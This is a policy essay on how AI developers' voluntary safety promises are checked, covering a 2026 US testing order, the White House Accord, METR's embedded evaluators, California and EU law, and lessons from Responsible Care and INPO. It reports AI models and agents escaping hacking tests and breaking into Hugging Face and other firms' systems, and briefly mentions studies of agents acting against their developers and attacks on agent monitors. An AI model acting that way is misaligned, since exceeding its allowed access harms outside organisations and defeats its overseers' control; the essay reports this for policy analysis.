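On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government test their most capable models. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the order. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

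The process has three steps:

1. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose the partners who will get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

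The 30-day limit was a compromise, according to CGTN. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and technology companies wanted 14. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give the government one day and still be within the order's terms. The order also rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told CGTN that the order was a step in the right direction. He wants the government to be able to block the release of models that threaten national security.

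Leading AI companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle how the testing would work, but the government kept the resulting framework private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers objected. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would give those companies an advantage over smaller rivals.

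There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew them could prepare its model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding how long the government gets for testing or what a company agrees to by taking part. Wang and colleagues could compare the 2023 promises with what companies published, but outsiders can't do the same for these testing arrangements without knowing what the companies agreed to do.

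### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

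This is a clear improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. The need for checks was also obvious by the time the Accord was signed, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. The Accord says companies should ensure that their models don't hack other systems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models first broke into other systems, and that executives had dismissed those concerns. An internal team can't do much if managers ignore it, so the board committee and the outside auditor may prove the most useful layers.

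The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord mentions that governments might later turn its measures into law, but sets no date.

It originally set no dates for the companies either. On 3 December the White House announced five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

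| Deadline | What each company will do | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
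| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Only if the company reports it |

Companies can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The promise about the board is weaker still. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting. The auditors report to the board committee, so the public may never learn their findings unless the companies or the auditors choose to publish them.

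A second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, The Next Web reported that month. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The testing promise is the hardest of the 2026 promises to break, because a company that skips an outside test can say that it wasn't appropriate.

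### Outside evaluators with inside access

AI companies have used outside testers for several years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given early and near-final versions of its o3 model to the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and to three independent groups, including METR. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4. But someone who tests a finished model learns little about how the company trained it or uses it internally.

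In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside AI companies might act against those companies' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was also free to tell readers whether a company had made it leave out anything important to its conclusions, and it reported that none had, with exceptions it pointed out.

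In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The team's six members got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

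METR had already shown that it was willing to criticise Anthropic. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR said publicly that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, then reviewed planned changes (METR, 2026). A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

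Outside reviewers can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put the most likely figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but "about two" would have given readers a much better idea of what the company believed, which they would probably never have learned without METR.

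The same subject also showed the limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

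Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR from assessing Anthropic. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

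The last objection seems the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked. Doing so after a critical report would look bad, so METR has some protection as long as people are watching. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to withhold some criticism. Social ties are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that those ties don't prevent it from disagreeing, although one example can't show how often it stays silent.

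EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An assessment that relies on redacted evidence is almost impossible for anyone else to repeat, but a second evaluator with the same access could at least check whether it reached the same conclusion from the same material.

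OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four groups makes OpenAI less dependent on any one group's judgment. But the agreed scopes could leave gaps between them, so it would help if OpenAI published what each group may and may not examine.

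### What California and the EU have made binding

Some of the promises are now law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework much like the one promised in Seoul, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

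SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says. Because a company can legally adopt a weak framework but breaks the law if it ignores a strong one, its lawyers have a reason to remove firm promises. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards when competitors do, and that would remain legal as long as OpenAI followed its own procedure. But a company can no longer change its framework quietly, and a false statement about whether it follows the framework can now lead to a fine.

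The EU's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies that breach these duties. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign that chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They also agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

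Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the code were slightly more transparent than others, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. The signatories may well have been more open already, so the difference is weak evidence of the code's effect.

| Promise | Who can check it | Is it now law? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Anyone | Yes in California, for large developers |
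| Hold back a model that is too risky (Seoul, 2024) | The company and any evaluators it admits | In California only if the company's own framework says so; the EU requires it to keep serious risks acceptable |
| Test models for severe risks (White House, 2023) | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | Yes in the EU; California requires a summary of the results |
| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | The company, evaluators and the AI Office | Yes in the EU; in California the framework must describe the protection |
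| Give the US government early access (June 2026) | The US government | No |
| Hire an external auditor (Accord, 2026) | Anyone, if the company names the auditor | No in California; the EU code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Have a board committee review compliance (Accord, 2026) | The company | No |

Protecting model weights, the promise with the least public evidence in 2023 and 2024, is now a legal duty in the EU. It will still be hard for the public to judge whether companies have become better at it, because the AI Office receives the details privately and California lets companies redact their frameworks for security reasons. Incidents may be easier to follow from January 2027, when California's emergency services office must start publishing an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it, without naming the companies.

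## Whether the lessons of content disclosure apply to AI developers

A frontier developer with a worrying test result, like an author who used ChatGPT, knows something that outsiders don't and may lose by admitting it. But the developer's result can matter to people who have never used its model, and publishing it may require the company to delay a product. The record of content disclosure is probably a good guide to whether developers will publish what they promised, but a poorer guide to whether they will hold back a dangerous model.

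### What the two cases share

Content disclosure and disclosure by AI developers both depend mainly on self-declaration. A developer chooses its tests, runs most of them itself and writes the report, much as an author decides what to enter on a journal's submission form. The thresholds are often vague too. A company that promised outside testing "where appropriate" has about as much discretion as an author whose journal exempts "light editing".

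In both cases, organisations also made promises faster than they changed their practices, and checks on them are weak. Even the evaluators who now work inside AI companies need those companies' permission to stay.

### Where developers differ

Readers and viewers often think less of people for using AI at all. An AI developer's customers already know that it sells AI, and many want the most capable model. News that a model is dangerously good at hacking may therefore attract customers as well as alarm them, while news that its safeguards fail has no such benefit. If developers respond to these incentives, they will disclose dangerous abilities more readily than weak safeguards. In that case, a long report on what a model can do is poor evidence that the company is open about its safety problems.

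Developers also have a reason for secrecy that authors lack, because details of their security or research could help thieves or competitors.

On the other hand, developers run a greater risk of exposure. Only a few companies build frontier models, and journalists, governments and the companies' own employees watch them closely. Many people may also know about a test result. If 30 employees know and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is

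1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

An author who polishes a paper alone faces nothing like this. The real figure could be much lower, though, because colleagues share loyalties and may all keep quiet for the same reasons.

Keeping a safety promise can also require much more than making a statement. An author who discloses permitted AI use has complied with the rule, but a developer that promised not to release a model with intolerable risks may have to give up months of revenue while its competitors carry on. The nearest equivalent in the content industries is a ban such as Getty's, under which a contributor who admits to using AI loses the sale.

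Finally, a failure may harm people who have no dealings with the developer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. Most of the developers' customers lost nothing, so they had little reason to punish either company. The public has more at stake than it does with an unlabelled advertisement, but customers may put less pressure on developers.

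### Whether to publish a bad test result

The rule that disclosure pays when p × E exceeds D shows how much these differences matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer finds that its new model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks fail far more often than it expected. Publishing the result would cost $40 million in lost and delayed contracts (D). Hiding it would cost $200 million if somebody exposed it (E). The company does better by publishing if the chance of exposure is above

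40 ÷ 200 = 20%.

Suppose a company would lose $200 million if results it had withheld became public. If only a few employees know the results and the chance of exposure is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $20 million. That is less than the cost of publishing, so the company keeps quiet. If an outside evaluator can read the results and publish its findings, the chance of exposure might rise to 40%. The expected cost of silence would then be $80 million, which is more than the cost of publishing, so the company should publish. But if the company can redact the evaluator's report and this lowers the chance to 15%, the expected cost falls to $30 million and silence again costs less than publishing.

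Now suppose the company has promised to hold back any model with this flaw, and that a three-month delay to fix it would cost $300 million. Disclosing the flaw would then cost $340 million in total, compared with $200 million for being exposed, so the company wouldn't disclose it even if exposure were certain. Better checks can make a company's statements more honest, but they can't by themselves make it keep such an expensive promise.

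Liability might lead a company to disclose the flaw and accept the delay. If the unfixed flaw had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage to other people, the expected damage would be $500 million, and a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the delay. But a company that could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt would expect to pay $100 million. Even if the flaw were certain to be exposed, hiding it would then cost the company $300 million on average, less than the $340 million cost of publishing and delaying.

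### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

The American chemical industry adopted a safety code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt it. The code contained more than 100 management practices. It told companies to reduce their waste and releases, but not by how much, and companies assessed their own progress. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for breaking the code.

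*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code worked. It used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories had to file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business.

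Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, and they then improved more slowly. After the code began, the average yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members. Among members it grew by only

10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points.

Members also did worse when King and Lenox measured improvement relative to each company's own sector, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms. This stricter test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The safest conclusion is that there was no sign that membership sped up improvement.

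King and Lenox suggest that the code could act as a "smoke screen" by making clean and dirty companies harder to tell apart. They also suggest that members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

According to later estimates for 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. The two results may differ because accidents stop production and injure a company's own staff, so managers have a reason to prevent them with or without a code.

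In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, Responsible Care required all members to get third-party certification.

Many people propose outside checks for AI developers too, so it matters whether certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification clearly didn't transform the programme, though it may have had a small effect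 that neither study could detect.

A likely reason is that certifiers checked how companies managed safety, and a company can have all the right procedures without polluting less. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will assess internal controls, so their audits could have the same problem unless they also test whether the controls work. For example, an auditor could try to steal model weights instead of only reading the security policy.

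Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party checks at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell whether it caused the fall.

### INPO, inspectors with an insurer and a regulator behind them

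American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO is also an industry body. Its members provide most of its roughly $110 million budget, and their chief executives sit on its board. But its checks are far more demanding than Responsible Care's were in the 1990s.

INPO describes them in its own part of NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026:

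1. Every plant gets an on-site evaluation about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025.
2. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and gives the plant a score from 1 to 5.
3. INPO tells the company's chief executive the results and checks that the company fixes the problems.
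4. INPO gives its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect what members pay for insurance.
5. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.
6. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the company hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

INPO used this power in the 1980s. Its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs.

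Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that shared liability explains why operators accepted such strict inspections. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. After Three Mile Island, operators realised they were in effect insuring one another. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

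In 1991 GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it found that the NRC had sometimes decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

Nuclear safety has improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns are far less frequent and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. It also reports setbacks, such as a rise in sudden reactor shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. But this is weaker evidence than the studies of Responsible Care, because every US operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Stricter regulation and growing experience may explain much of the improvement. A before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look effective too, since the whole chemical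 industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 companies | All US nuclear operators | Six companies in the White House Accord |
| Who checks | Each company itself | INPO and staff from other plants | Each company, and the outsiders it hires or admits |
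| Who sees the results | The trade association | The company, its insurer and sometimes the NRC | The company's board; the public sees what evaluators can publish |
| What a failing company risks | Gentle pressure from other members | Higher premiums, suspension and action by the NRC | Bad publicity, and fines where a law applies |

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and an accident at one could damage them all. That shared risk gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but it doesn't stop a company from saving money on its own safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this kind of free riding among the main challenges for self-regulation.

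The sanctions AI developers face are closer to those under Responsible Care than to those under INPO. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members and less competition between them, and could rely on the NRC to punish companies that cheated. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of King's later views, says effective programmes need outside coercion and impartial evaluation of compliance. Developers have begun to accept outside evaluation, but so far only a government can do much to penalise a company that fails.

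INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, on the grounds that staff speak more frankly if the public won't read what they say. If INPO works, it does so by informing people who can act on the reports rather than the public. A complete report to a regulator or an insurer might likewise improve AI safety more than a heavily redacted public one. The public would then have to trust whoever received it, which is easier if a separate regulator also carries out inspections, as the NRC does.

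### Who could act as gatekeeper

No company controls access to the market for frontier models the way Valve controls access to Steam's customers. Cloud providers come closest, because most developers need to rent computing power from them, and they could refuse to serve a company that doesn't publish its test results. But the largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build their own models and have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. They would lose revenue by turning a developer away, and they might face an antitrust complaint if that developer was a competitor.

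Large customers could ask for test results before signing a contract, and this possibility may already have made some developers that sell mainly to businesses more open. But a bank will probably care more about whether a model leaks the bank's data than whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

Insurers have a better reason to investigate because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer could demand an evaluator's full report and charge more for weak safeguards. But this only works if developers need insurance, which depends on whether courts would make them pay for the harm. Insurers would also struggle to price catastrophes that have never happened, and might exclude them. A law that made developers share the cost of one another's accidents, like the Price-Anderson Act, would give them a reason to inspect one another. It would also help cover damage that the company responsible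 couldn't afford to pay for alone.

Governments have the most power to make AI developers disclose information. They can demand documents that a company would not publish voluntarily, and the EU can restrict a model's access to its market. Their interests are mixed, though, because they also want their own companies to succeed and may want to use the most capable models themselves. They still seem the best candidates to enforce disclosure, and insurers are a plausible second if liability becomes clearer.

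### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A journal can require disclosure whether or not other journals do, but a developer that delays a model when its competitors don't may lose customers to them. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

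On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for these companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions, and they want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide.

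The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the law forbids competitors to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The case will probably depend largely on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. The four leaders spoke on the same day, which helps the plaintiffs, but endorsing a proposal is different from promising to carry it out.

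The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that private agreements between powerful companies shouldn't control AI safety. This is a good objection to a secret deal, but it is less convincing against a public proposal that included a request for the government's help.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wrote that the government didn't need to take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of common federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

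Antitrust regulators could instead publish guidance on which safety discussions they consider acceptable. That would probably be quicker than an exemption passed by Congress. But it wouldn't prevent customers from suing, whereas an exemption could.

Antitrust law was a problem for Responsible Care too. King and Lenox note that it often restricts how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, which partly explains the association's gentle approach. For AI developers, an agreement to publish the same kinds of test results would limit competition much less than an agreement to slow down, so it is probably legally safer. But the publishing agreement would also do less good if the main danger is that competition leads companies to release models too early.

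### When admitting an incident leads to an investigation

Liability made stock image libraries ask where their pictures came from, but it could make AI developers less open if the companies that admit problems are the ones regulators punish.

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from tests of their hacking abilities and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Chinese business news site Yicai reported in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) that the EU had asked both companies for more information in October and planned to open formal investigations as early as December. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the EU was still assessing the companies' replies, and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The AI Act may not apply, however. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption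 for research covers such tests.

Hacking other companies is serious enough to justify an investigation, whoever reveals it. But if the EU imposes fines, other developers may conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic should have kept quiet. The invented example shows why, even without a promise to delay the model. Suppose a regulator fines the developer $60 million for the flaw, however the regulator learns about it. D rises from $40 million to $100 million and E from $200 million to $260 million, so the company now needs a chance of exposure above

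100 ÷ 260 = 38%

before publishing pays, instead of 20%. A fine that treats honest and secretive companies alike therefore encourages secrecy. To keep the threshold at 20%, the regulator would have to fine a company that hid the flaw $300 million, five times as much as one that disclosed it:

(40 + 60) ÷ (200 + 300) = 20%.

A regulator could also reduce the fine for companies that report problems promptly, as the Environmental Protection Agency did for the factories that Short and Toffel studied. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents also helps, because it makes failing to report an offence in itself. This duty is easier to enforce when a model breaks into another company's systems than when it produces a bad test result, because the other company may notice and complain. Only the developer, its staff and an evaluator may know about a test, so the regulator depends on one of them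 to reveal the result. Leniency for companies that come forward therefore matters most for test results.
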